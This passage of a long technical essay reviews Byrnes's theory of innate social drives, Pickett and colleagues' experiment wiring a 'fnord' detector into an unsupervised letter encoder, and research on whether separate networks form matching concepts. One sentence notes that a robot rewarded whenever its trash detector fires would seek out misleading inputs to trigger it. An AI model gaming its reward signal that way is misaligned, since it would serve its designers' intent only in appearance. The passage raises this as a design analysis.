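Studies of helping come closer. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 experiment in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, because happy rats might make a particular squeak that other rats might simply find rewarding. Rats may also have compassion but not spite, since he found no evidence that they go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

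An innate response to a sound, such as a squeak, could explain more of human social feeling than Byrnes allows. A crude detector for crying could train a predictor to recognise suffering, just as a crude detector for spiders could train one to recognise spiders, without any gap in attention. Byrnes doubts that innate responses to facial expressions are the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, but blind people can still hear crying. The desire to be admired is harder to explain this way, because admiration has no equally distinctive sound.

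### Drifting concepts and averted eyes

The cortex keeps learning, so the activity that represents distress at the age of 5 may not represent it at 40. A predictor that had stopped learning would gradually become less accurate. This one can adjust every time Tom feels distress and pays attention to it, because each occasion provides a new label. A reader suggested that somebody who saw no faces for months might lose the capacity for compassion. Byrnes doesn't think his theory clearly predicts this. Adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests to him that concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. A person in isolation also still has feelings of their own, which would keep providing labels for the predictor.

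Avoidance is a bigger problem. If Zoe's misery is unpleasant for Tom, he can cheer her up, but he can also leave the room. Byrnes accepts that people do this, citing workers who burn out and leave jobs helping traumatised people. *Social drives 1* lists several other ways to stop the circuit from firing fully: seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as actually doing fine. People have a motive to adopt any of these views, so a drive for compassion can encourage dehumanisation.

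Byrnes thinks the harder question is why people don't always look away. Part of his answer is that they like to imagine others admiring their kindness. Anxiety also draws their attention back to the sufferer, and love and other social drives keep them involved. People also can't choose to believe that Zoe is happy, because the cortex learns its picture of the world by predicting what will happen, not by picking the most pleasant belief. These answers are plausible, but most depend on drives outside the circuit. A designer who copied only the circuit might build a robot that learns to point its camera away from people in distress.

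### Could people simply learn to care?

A simpler theory is that babies learn to value other people because other people keep them alive. In Northeastern University's *What if people from different cultures and economic backgrounds have different brain wiring?* (2018), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says that evidence does not support the idea that people are "prewired for social bonding". She and her colleagues start from the infant's long dependence on its caregivers, which gives it a powerful reason to become attached to them. *What Is Social about Autism?* suggests this could work because parents feed babies, keep them warm and calm them down, which is highly rewarding and drives social learning.

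Food alone can't explain attachment. *Social Regulation of Negative Valence Systems During Development* cites Harry Harlow's finding that monkeys become attached to caregivers that provide comforting contact. *Attachment Security in Infancy* reports that children become attached to a caregiver who is present but doesn't feed them, and even to one who abuses them. Barrett's side can explain the monkeys' attachment, since touch also calms a baby. Attachment to an abuser is harder to explain as a learned response to good care, though abusive parents may still provide some warmth and food. But even an innate attachment to a parent wouldn't show that people innately care about a stranger's pain.

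In another theory, empathy is a by-product of learning in general. *Against empathy-by-default*, by Byrnes, quotes the AI and neuroscience researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a brain that has learned to value its own happiness will also value other people's, because it represents the two similarly. Byrnes replies that a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta cheese, which looks much the same, but one bite will correct the mistake. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might at first enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but would soon learn that someone else's hug doesn't feel like anything. His reply is convincing as long as learning stays on. His own theory depends on the same overlap between concepts, which it preserves by turning learning off at the right moments.

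Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued in reply to the article that people mostly learn to be decent because it benefits them, and come to treat decency as a moral principle. Byrnes answered that using a bookmark is also useful, but nobody considers it wicked to lose their place in a book, and people drop the habit as soon as it stops being useful. Barnett agreed that only some habits become moral, and suggested that these are the ones people are taught to see that way, perhaps because having moral commitments makes others trust them. This explains the content of moral rules fairly well, but not why children care about their teachers' approval. Byrnes's innate drive is still a reasonable candidate for explaining that.

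Both sides could be partly right. Byrnes thinks that a hungry person who is given good food may come to see the giver as a friend because of it. A child could then learn whose feelings matter from being cared for, with a fixed circuit making it possible for anyone's feelings to matter to the child.

### Experiments that would count against it

Byrnes suggests looking for the social attention reflex by tracing where the brainstem's face-detecting cells send their signals and studying each target. If researchers traced every such detector and found no target that briefly reduces attention to the body, the hypothesis would lose its central step. If they found one, they could silence it in rats. The rats should still recognise their companions and react to their own pain, but stop responding to their companions' feelings. If the rats still freed only their friends, that would count against the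 circuit in rats, but not necessarily in humans, since Byrnes allows that rats may rely on squeaks.

A test in humans could use a faint pulse of warmth on the skin, which Byrnes counts as a signal about the body. Experimenters would deliver the pulse just as a face on a screen turned towards the volunteer or an equally striking object appeared. They would have to record which pulses the volunteers detected rather than ask about lapses in attention, because people rarely notice such short lapses. If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, volunteers should miss more pulses when the face turns towards them than when the object appears. If they detected just as many with the face, or more, the proposed lapse probably doesn't exist. That result would also make the rival explanation, a crude detector for crying, more likely, because it doesn't require a lapse.

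## Recognising a word in an unknown alphabet

A crude detector needs an input that the designer can identify in advance. The designer of a trash module meant to work on any robot has no such input, but may still know how concepts relate to one another. In English text, for example, H often follows T, no matter what the letters look like or which sense perceives them. Built-in knowledge of this kind is a relational prior. Pickett and colleagues tested whether such a prior is enough to build in a response, using letters in place of objects and a written word in place of trash.

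### The task

A learner receives a long series of inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, each a list of numbers. Each input stands for one letter, given by a function φ. The designer knows the alphabet but not φ. Nobody tells the learner which letter an input stands for, or even whether two inputs stand for the same letter.

After training, the learner receives new strings of *n* inputs. It has to respond if and only if a string spells a chosen word *t*₁*t*₂…*t*ₙ, meaning φ(*x*ᵢ) = *t*ᵢ at every position. It gets no feedback, so it can't learn from its mistakes.

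The word was "fnord", from the *Illuminatus!* novels, whose characters have an innate fear of it. It is so rare that a learner may not encounter it during training. Pickett and colleagues took text from English Wikipedia, removed the spaces and punctuation, and replaced each letter with a randomly chosen picture representing it. One version used handwritten letters, with capitals and small letters mixed, and the other used photographs, such as apples for A, beds for F and buses for N. They also scrambled the pixels in the same way for every picture, so that a network couldn't rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. The learner saw about two million pictures during training, many of them repeats, and was tested on pictures it had never seen.

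The learner has to work out which pictures show the same letter at the same time as it works out which letter they show. If it already knew which pictures belonged together, it would only have to solve a substitution cipher, in which each letter of a message consistently stands for another. Appearance is a poor guide to the grouping, because a handwritten "a" can be closer to an "o", pixel by pixel, than a crossed "z" is to an uncrossed one. Sorting the handwriting into 26 groups by similarity put only 29% of the pictures under the right letter, even when the true labels were used to name the groups as favourably as possible.

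### What letter pairs can identify

The designer builds in only one piece of information about the letters, a table of how often each letter follows each of the others. Bi(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the letter after *x* is *y*. For example, Bi(H|T) is about 0.14. The counts come from Wikipedia, and the table stays fixed during training.

An invented alphabet of three symbols shows how such a table can reveal which picture is which.

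| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a learner can tell three kinds of picture apart but doesn't know which symbol each one represents. Counting them doesn't help, because all three symbols are equally common in the long run. But one kind follows itself 60% of the time, so it must be A. Of the other two, the one that follows A more often must be B.

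In an alphabet of three symbols, A might lead to B, B to C, and C back to A, each with a probability of 0.8. Each symbol leads to itself and to the remaining symbol with a probability of 0.1 each. If the learner calls every A "B", every B "C" and every C "A", all nine probabilities stay the same. The right names and the rotated names fit any text equally well, so more data can't help the learner choose between them.

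There are six ways to name three kinds of picture. The next table scores each naming by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual next symbols.

| How the learner names the pictures | First alphabet | Cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 38% | 53% |
| Rotated by one place or two | 37% | 53% |
| B and C swapped | 32% | 12% |
| A swapped with B, or A with C | 30% | 12% |

In the cycle, the learner can reject the three namings that run backwards, but it can only guess among the other three. In the first alphabet, the rotated namings fit slightly less well than the correct one. After 100 symbols, the correct naming is typically about 50 times as probable as a rotated one, and the ratio keeps growing. More data therefore lets the learner overcome a near-symmetry, but not an exact one.

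English letters have no such exact symmetry, but some have almost the same frequency. L and H each make up about 3.67% of the Wikipedia text, so a learner couldn't distinguish them using letter frequencies alone. It could using the pair table, because H so often follows T.

Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, prove a more general result for learning from unpaired speech and text. They assume that each sound depends only on its own label, and that no label's pattern of frequencies across positions in a sequence is a weighted mixture of the other labels' patterns. Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the statistics of the sounds also gets the labels nearly right. The second condition is stricter than necessary for the first toy alphabet, which fails it because every symbol has a probability of one third at every position.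 Yang and colleagues argue that the condition is necessary, but their argument uses sequences in which neighbouring labels are independent, unlike neighbouring letters in English.

### Turning the table into a training signal

The part of the system that learns is the encoder, a small network with 64 hidden units and random starting weights. It takes one picture and returns 26 probabilities, one for each letter. In the formulas below, *e*ᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to letter *j* for picture *i*. Training uses pairs of neighbouring pictures:

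1. The encoder returns its 26 probabilities for the first picture.
2. The table converts them into a prediction for the second: *d*ᵢ₊₁,ᵧ = Σₓ Bi(*y*|*x*) *e*ᵢ,ₓ.
3. The same encoder returns 26 probabilities for the second picture, without using the first.
4. The training procedure changes the encoder's weights so that the prediction and the second set of probabilities fit together better.

In the first toy alphabet, suppose the encoder gives the first picture a 90% probability of being A and 10% of being B. The prediction for the second picture is then 0.9 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which is 55% for A, 32% for B and 13% for C.

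Simply rewarding agreement between the two would leave a loophole. An encoder could ignore the pictures and always return the ordinary letter frequencies. The table would turn these into the same frequencies again, and the agreement would be perfect. Pickett and colleagues therefore use a contrastive loss, which requires the prediction to single out the right picture from a large batch of *N* pictures:

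*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln( Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *e*ₖⱼ ).

The formula describes a guessing game. For each picture *i*, a player draws a letter *j* from the prediction *d*ᵢ, then draws a picture from the batch, choosing each picture *k* with probability proportional to *e*ₖⱼ, the probability that *k* shows letter *j*. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance of drawing picture *i* itself, and the loss falls as that chance rises.

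In a batch of 1,000 pictures, an encoder that ignores its input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right next picture. If a perfect encoder has just seen a T and the next picture is an H, it gives H a probability of 14%. About 37 pictures in the batch show an H, so the right one gets 0.14/37, or about 3.8 in 1,000. This gain comes entirely from letters predicting their neighbours. If the text were in random order, a perfect encoder would score no better than one that ignored the pictures.

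Training with the table also lets the designer know in advance which output will represent each letter. Each of the encoder's outputs corresponds to a particular row of the table, so swapping the outputs for F and W would make the predictions worse, whereas swapping two hidden units would change nothing. The sixth output therefore comes to mean F, and the designer can wire something to it before training begins.

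The experiment used a fixed word detector. For a string of five pictures, it adds the log probabilities that the first is F, the second N, the third O, the fourth R and the fifth D, and responds if the total is above a threshold θ. Detecting a different word only requires connecting the detector to different outputs.

### How well it worked

Pickett and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 strings that spelled "fnord" and 10,000 that didn't. They also measured how often the encoder correctly identified single letters in a test where every letter was equally common.

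| What the training used | "Fnord", handwriting | "Fnord", photographs | Letters, handwriting | Letters, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter pairs, contrastive loss | 99.88% | 85.49% | 82.14% | 23–24% |
| Letter pairs, simple matching | 98.18% | 81.90% | 66.71% | 21.08% |
| Single-letter frequencies, contrastive loss | 64.12% | 56.08% | 4.47% | 4.74% |
| Single-letter frequencies, simple matching | 69.08% | 47.47% | 4.39% | 3.82% |
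| True labels | Not tested | Not tested | 82.26% | 33.36% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 3.85% | 3.85% |

The method worked with letter pairs but not with single-letter frequencies. It also worked for other words. Across 2,000 words and random strings of 2 to 11 letters, some of which never occurred in the training text, average accuracy was 99.09% on handwriting and 83.73% on photographs. As expected, longer words were easier to detect, because a wrong string has to resemble the word at more positions to be mistaken for it.

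On handwriting, the encoder identified letters almost as well as the same network trained with labels. The gap is narrow partly because this small network falls short of the best systems trained with labels, which score about 96% on these letters. On photographs, the network trained with labels did clearly better than the encoder.

The detector could be right 85% of the time even though the encoder named fewer than a quarter of the photographs correctly, because the encoder learned common letters first and its accuracy was measured with rare letters like Q counting as much as common ones like E. In the best run on photographs, the encoder recognised E by training step 100, A by step 1,200 and T by step 2,300. By step 7,400, it could recognise 12 letters more than half the time, including N, O, R and D but not F.

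Researchers had already trained programs to read without labels. Liu, Chen and Deng (2017), in *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics*, did this for printed letters. With single-letter frequencies, their program got about 71% of the letters wrong. Using letter pairs from the same kind of text reduced the error to 9.59%, compared with 4.63% for training with labels. Gupta, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2018), in *Learning to Read by Spelling*, trained one network to read whole lines of text while a second network tried to distinguish its output from real English. The first network read 96.2% of the characters in a scanned book correctly. To stop it from producing plausible English unrelated to the picture, they let it see only two or three characters at a time.

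Pickett and colleagues don't cite either paper, and their claim that the literature offers few solutions is too strong if it covers reading without labels. Their experiment does add scrambled pixels and a response wired in before training. It also starts from random weights, whereas Liu and colleagues used image features from an existing image-recognition network.

### Why it took 64 attempts

A single training run usually got stuck with some letters misnamed, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 encoders from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. Selecting by loss needs no labels, so it doesn't undermine the result, but the process took about three hours on a graphics processor for a very simple set of pictures.

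The loss seems to be a good guide to the right answer. When the researchers trained the encoder with true labels, the contrastive loss also fell, and the stuck runs achieved only a little over half of that reduction. But the right answer is hard to reach by small changes. An encoder that has H and L the wrong way round would have to change many weights together, and its predictions may be worse partway through than at the start. Liu and colleagues plotted their own loss and found high barriers of this sort between poor solutions and good ones.

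*Decipherment Complexity in 1:1 Substitution Ciphers* (Nuhn and Ney, 2013) suggests that no method will always avoid this. It proves that finding the best solution to a substitution cipher, as scored by a table of letter-pair frequencies, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Pickett and colleagues nevertheless call such ciphers fairly trivial, which can also be true because the theorem concerns the worst case and a long English text is far from that. Better search methods might therefore reduce the number of attempts considerably, although teaching the encoder the common letters first didn't reliably work.

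The restarts also make the method a doubtful model of animals, because a designer can train 64 networks and keep one, whereas a young beaver has only one brain.

### The threshold depends on how common the word is

The researchers didn't tell the detector which test strings spelled "fnord", but they used the fact that half of them did to set its threshold, so that it would respond to about half the strings. One fixed threshold wouldn't have worked, because the best value was about 10⁻³ per letter for handwriting and 10⁻⁸ for photographs.

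If the detector is 99.88% accurate on ordinary strings, it raises about 12 false alarms in every 10,000 of them. If only one string in a million spelled "fnord", the same threshold would produce about 1,200 false alarms for every real case. The designer could raise the threshold for a rare word, but the detector might then miss more real cases. The published accuracies are only for sets in which half the strings spelled "fnord".

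A robot that had to stop for children would have the same difficulty. Its designer would need to know what fraction of the things it meets are children, which varies from house to house. If the threshold were set to produce the usual fraction of stops, a robot in a house with no children would stop for whatever its encoder represented as most like a child.

### When the world changes

The method assumes that the relations between concepts stay the same when the senses change. Pickett and colleagues made this true by taking both the table and the training text from Wikipedia, and they leave other sources of English for future tests.

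When Liu and colleagues replaced their table of letter-pair frequencies with ones counted from three collections of news reports, the error rose only from 9.59% to between 10.56% and 12.55%. These frequencies evidently don't depend much on what a text is about.

Larger units are more sensitive. In *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) match recorded speech to unrelated text using the 2,048 most common English syllables. In one comparison, they replaced half of the text that suited the recordings with text from elsewhere.

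| Source of the replacement text | Characters wrong |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33.0% |
| News | 39.4% |
| Wikipedia | 42.8% |
| Captions for pictures | 75.6% |

A plausible reason is that a text's subject affects syllable frequencies much more than letter frequencies. Concepts such as "trash" and "child" are probably more like syllables in this respect. How often trash appears next to a chair depends on the household, so frequencies measured in some homes could mislead a robot in others.

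### From 26 letters to a house

A table of all pairs of 26 letters has 676 entries, while one for 30,000 words would have 900 million. At eight bits per entry, the word table would take 7.2 billion bits, more than the 6 billion or so that the whole human genome can hold. A set of rules could be much more compact, and Pickett and colleagues suggest using a trained language model instead of a table. But their loss feeds in a mixture of probabilities, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "cot", whereas language models normally take definite words.

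Speech researchers have already worked with far more than 26 symbols. *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (2024) describes experiments with 1,024 to 4,096 words, but it made the task easier by removing all rarer words from both the speech and the text, so that their statistics matched exactly. On a standard collection of recorded books, the best system of Wang and colleagues got 17.5% of characters wrong when speech and text matched exactly and 33.3% when they didn't. These systems are designed for speech and start from networks that have already learned useful features of it. They are therefore good evidence that a couple of thousand concepts can be named from their relations, but weaker evidence about a learner that starts from nothing with unlabelled sensors.

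A house also differs from a text in ways that a bigger table wouldn't fix. Letters arrive one at a time, each in its own picture. A robot's camera shows a wrapper, a chair and part of a dog at once, with nothing to mark where one ends and the next begins. What the robot sees also depends on where it goes, so the statistics would change as it learned to move around.

In the 2025 version of their paper, for the Cognitive Science Society, Pickett and colleagues take up the danger that a robot might mistake a dog for trash. They suspect that a large enough web of relations would prevent this, because if "trash" meant dog, nothing would be left for "leash" or "wag" to mean. They say this conjecture needs experiments. The letters give it some support, since the encoder doesn't settle on calling an E a W. But the toy cycle shows that the web also has to be asymmetric, because adding symbols to a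 perfect cycle would only add wrong namings that fit.

They also suggest that the human drive for social acceptance could be innate in a similar way. Their result shows that this is possible in principle, and a small table would easily fit in a genome, but the result is not evidence that genes contain one.

### Recognition without action

The system recognises the word but never acts on it. Nain and Pickett (2024) summarise the work in *Building Innate Knowledge into Modality-Agnostic AI Systems*, where they call it an existence proof and list built-in drives, more complex senses, changed conditions and larger scale as further steps. The 2025 paper reports the same experiments as the 2024 one, so it takes none of these steps.

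According to Pickett and colleagues, the simplest way to produce action would be to reward the robot whenever its trash detector fires. The robot would then learn for itself how to set the detector off. This would make false alarms more serious, because the robot would have a reason to seek out misleading inputs that it would otherwise meet only by chance.

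## Whether separate learners form matching concepts

A designer could not write out by hand how thousands of household concepts relate to one another, but could copy the relations from a network that has already learned them. This would work only if the new learner arranged its concepts in much the same way. If both networks put "child" close to "adult" and far from "lamp", software could find the new learner's concept of a child by its place among the others. Pickett and colleagues could rely on such a match for letters because their table and their training text both came from Wikipedia. It is an open question whether a robot's concepts would match those of a network trained on different data.

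### The platonic representation hypothesis

A trained network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which we can picture as a point in space. Inputs that the network treats as similar are close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and train on more varied data and tasks. The paper predicts this even for one network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

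Huh and colleagues base part of their argument on how often things occur together. Suppose cups appear in 1% of all scenes but in 10% of scenes with a saucer. The ratio of these frequencies is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, given enough data, learn embeddings whose similarities equal these logarithms, apart from a constant. If every scene corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, the ratios are the same for pictures and sentences, so the similarities are too. They acknowledge that this condition fails in practice, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

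Comparing two networks number by number would be useless, because reordering a network's units changes the numbers without changing what it computes. Huh and colleagues instead compare each item's neighbours. For *n* items, let *A*ᵢ be the *k* items closest to item *i* in one network, and *B*ᵢ the *k* closest in the other. The score is the average overlap:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*.

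In an invented example with five items, a picture network puts dogs closest to wolves, which look like them, while a text network puts dogs closest to cats, the other common pet.

| Item | Nearest two, pictures | Nearest two, text | Shared at *k* = 1 | Shared at *k* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 1 | 2 |
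| Car | Bus, cat | Bus, cat | 1 | 2 |
| Bus | Car, cat | Car, cat | 1 | 2 |

With *k* = 1 the score is 4/5, or 0.8. With *k* = 2 it is 10/10, and the disagreement about dogs disappears. The score expected by chance also rises with *k*, from 0.25 to 0.5 here.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set *k* to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether that score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

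### Matching pictures to words without examples

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether such similarities are enough to match pictures to words when nobody supplies a matched example. For each of *N* categories, they averaged the embeddings of many pictures, and separately the embeddings of several phrases that name the category. *X*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between picture categories *i* and *j*, and *Y* holds the similarities between the words. A matching π assigns each picture category to a word, and the best matching minimises

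Σᵢⱼ ℓ( *X*(*i*, *j*), *Y*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) ),

where ℓ measures how much two similarities differ. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because the cost of each assignment depends on all the others, so a program can't settle the categories one at a time. Ten categories have about 3.6 million possible matchings, which a computer can check one by one, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

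Schnaus and colleagues tried 33 vision models and 27 language models. With ten categories, most combinations did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best vision model was from DINOv2, a family trained on unlabelled images. It reached 80% with one language model and photo collection, and 100% with a different language model and collection.

Larger matching problems could be solved only for some choices of categories. The researchers started with collections of 100 categories and picked the subsets whose similarities agreed best between pictures and words. Many subsets of fewer than 40 categories could then be matched accurately, but accuracy fell as the subsets grew. Picking these subsets required knowing the correct matches, so the results show that such subsets exist but don't show that a designer could find one for a new learner.

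Finding the best matching is also difficult. In one test with ten categories, a standard approximate method got 38% of the matches right, while methods that found the true minimum got 100%. A matching that is nearly the best can therefore be mostly wrong, much as Pickett and colleagues' encoders got stuck with some letters misnamed. The running time of Schnaus and colleagues' own method grows with the fifth power of the number of concepts, so matching 4,000 concepts would take about ten billion times as long as matching 40.

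A later method avoids this by matching clusters first and then finding one transformation of the whole space. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tested it on 21 combinations of vision and language models. To classify a photograph, they moved its embedding into the language model's space and chose the closest category name. With ten categories, this was right 47.4% of the time on average, and it worked better when the two spaces were more similar.

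### Translating between text models

Two text models should be easier to match than a text model and a vision model. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that translates embeddings from one text model into those of another. It receives a large set of embeddings from each model, computed from different passages, and learns to meet four requirements:

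- A second network can't tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that passes through the shared space and back to its own model comes out unchanged.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back also comes out unchanged.
- Translation preserves the similarities between embeddings.

The researchers tested each translator on batches of 8,192 passages. The translated embedding was closest to the right target for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were so alike that their embeddings matched without translation, but vec2vec also did well where untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance.

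The conditions are fairly restrictive. Both models handled the same kind of data, English text, and each supplied about a million embeddings. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best translator. Translators could also fail on unfamiliar material. One found the right target for 84% of passages like those it had trained on, but for 53% of tweets and 1% of medical records. A translator might fail in the same way if a robot moved to an unusual house.

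### Agreement up to a rotation

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that some learners must agree. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. Training pulls the embeddings of each pair together, while another part of the objective stops the network from giving every input the same embedding. The theorem concerns an idealised world with a finite number of states, and it makes four assumptions:

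1. Each sense gives every state its own distinct observation.
2. Both learners' training pairs link the same states equally often.
3. Each learner reaches the best possible value of its objective.
4. The best solution is unique, apart from rotations of the whole space.

The two learners' embeddings then differ by a single rotation, which may include a mirror reflection. This is because, under the first assumption, a sense only renames each state, so we can rewrite each learner's objective in terms of the states themselves. Under the second assumption, the two rewritten objectives are identical, so they have the same solutions.

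A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, but a designer still has to find it before attaching anything to a particular point. If each embedding has *k* numbers, *k* matched examples are generally enough, so a typical network with 768-number embeddings needs 768. With unmatched data, the designer can find the rotation from finer irregularities in how the points are distributed, but not from averages and correlations, which are the same in every direction in this kind of JEPA.

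Real data break the assumptions because a caption describes only part of a photograph, so Balestriero and LeCun also ran experiments. They trained one text network on pairs of descriptions of the same picture, a second on pairs of fragments from the same text, and a third to predict the next word. They matched each network to DINOv2 without examples, using the method from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. In the table, a guess from 100 categories counts as right if the true category is among the network's top five.

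| Text network | Parameters | Right, 10 categories | Right, 100 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two descriptions of one picture | 109 million | 86.0% | 64.4% |
| Two fragments of one text | 109 million | 78.1% | 46.7% |
| Next word | 109 million | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | 8 billion | 83.4% | 47.6% |

What a learner treats as related therefore matters a great deal, as the theorem suggests. However, the best network had indirect help from pictures, though it never saw one. Someone had to know which descriptions belonged to the same picture, and image-processing software had written most of the descriptions.

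In a second paper, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) remove most of that help. They had a language model write two descriptions of an imagined photograph for each of ten million Wikipedia sentences. A small network trained on these descriptions scored 0.188 on Huh and colleagues' measure of agreement with a DINOv2 model. The best of 30 language models of up to 284 billion parameters scored 0.169.

### Reasoning from ten pairs

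The second paper is mainly about connecting language to data that hardly anyone has described in words, such as fluid simulations or recordings of brain activity during sleep. Balestriero and LeCun start with a network already trained on the data and a text network trained only on writing about the subject. They use ten matched examples to fit a single linear map between the two, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. To answer a question about a new simulation, the system maps the simulation into the text network's space, retrieves the five closest descriptions and gives them to a language model.

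This method scored 66.2 on open questions about simulations. Models that accept images as well as text, fine-tuned on the same ten pairs, scored 51.3 at best. Replacing the retrieved descriptions with random ones lowered the score to 36.4, so the answers did depend on the simulation. The figure of ten is a little misleading, because a few hundred other pairs were used to choose the training descriptions and other settings, though no network was trained on them.

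The paper also proves a limit on any such matching. Suppose a vision network represents both the shape and the colour of cones, cubes and spheres, but the texts mention only shape. The text network can match only what the texts predict about the vision network's embeddings, so more examples or a better method can't recover the colours.

A designer who wants to use matching concepts to produce behaviour also needs them to have matching effects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the change in a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to output that word. They used some of the words to work out a rotation that maps these changes from one network to another, then applied it to the changes for other words. When they took the change from "dog" to "elephant" from a text-only model and added it to a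 model that reads images, that model reported an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

That second model had learned from pictures paired with text. In an image classifier that had never seen text, the borrowed change had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own change. It raised the right category above closely related ones in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. DINOv2, which has no labelled outputs, showed no such agreement with language models. A robot that forms its own concepts would resemble DINOv2 in this respect.

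### How much do the arrangements agree?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the original comparison with far more items. With *k* still at 10, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When *k* grew with the collection, the agreement between vision and language models held steady.

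This is the disagreement about dogs from the invented example, on a larger scale. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision model's closest match is a car seen from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Longer captions helped only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

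Some of the reported agreement also comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that embeddings with more dimensions can look similar by chance, and that networks with more layers give researchers more chances to find a pair of layers that match well. They shuffled the items to measure how unrelated data would score, and corrected for this. Most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about the overall layout. It reports that relations converge both locally and globally, but that exact distances converge much less.

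For language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on a common measure of overall similarity. Two networks with the same design can therefore score as similar without having learned anything. This effect can't explain the similarity between vision and language networks, because an untrained text network in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments was no more similar to a vision network than chance would predict.

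Researchers also disagree about whether language models will keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement among vision models or among language models.

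The critics' objections are compatible with the successful matching experiments. Telling ten or a hundred categories apart needs only the broad arrangement of concepts, which nearly all these studies find that separate learners share. A designer could probably rely on that arrangement to find "person" or "animal", but could rely on it much less to tell a child from a short adult.

### What a designer could ship

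A designer could supply a template made of embeddings from an existing network, with one of them marked with a response, such as "stop" for "child". A template of 2,000 concepts with 768 numbers each would hold about 1.5 million numbers. After the robot had formed its own concepts, software would look for the transformation that best fits the template to them, and attach the response to whichever concept matched "child". Exact distances agree less well between learners than relations do, so it might be safer to store each concept's nearest neighbours than the distances.

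Unlike the table of letter pairs, which guided the encoder's training, this template would do nothing until the robot had learned. It also relies on the robot having a single concept for each one in the template. If the robot had separate concepts for crawling and walking children, a one-to-one matching would leave one out.

Known examples would make the match more reliable. Suppose the template contains a left hand, a left glove, a right hand and a right glove, and each hand is close to its own glove. Swapping left and right throughout leaves every similarity the same, so the robot can't tell from its data which is which. One known example of a left glove would identify all four, just as naming one symbol would identify the others in the three-letter cycle.

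*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a program that had to pair two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already knew. Its accuracy rose from about 80% with 21 known concepts to 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

A robot could get some known examples from fixed addresses. For instance, it is at the dock whenever current flows through its charging contacts, so the concept that is reliably active at those times probably stands for the dock. Simple detectors could supply other examples. These examples might even help the trash module, if the designer knew a few of the robot's lines, such as the battery and the bumper. A handful of examples wouldn't be enough to determine a rotation in 768 dimensions, but they could rule out some wrong matches that fit the template as well as the right one.

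### Different senses and different goals

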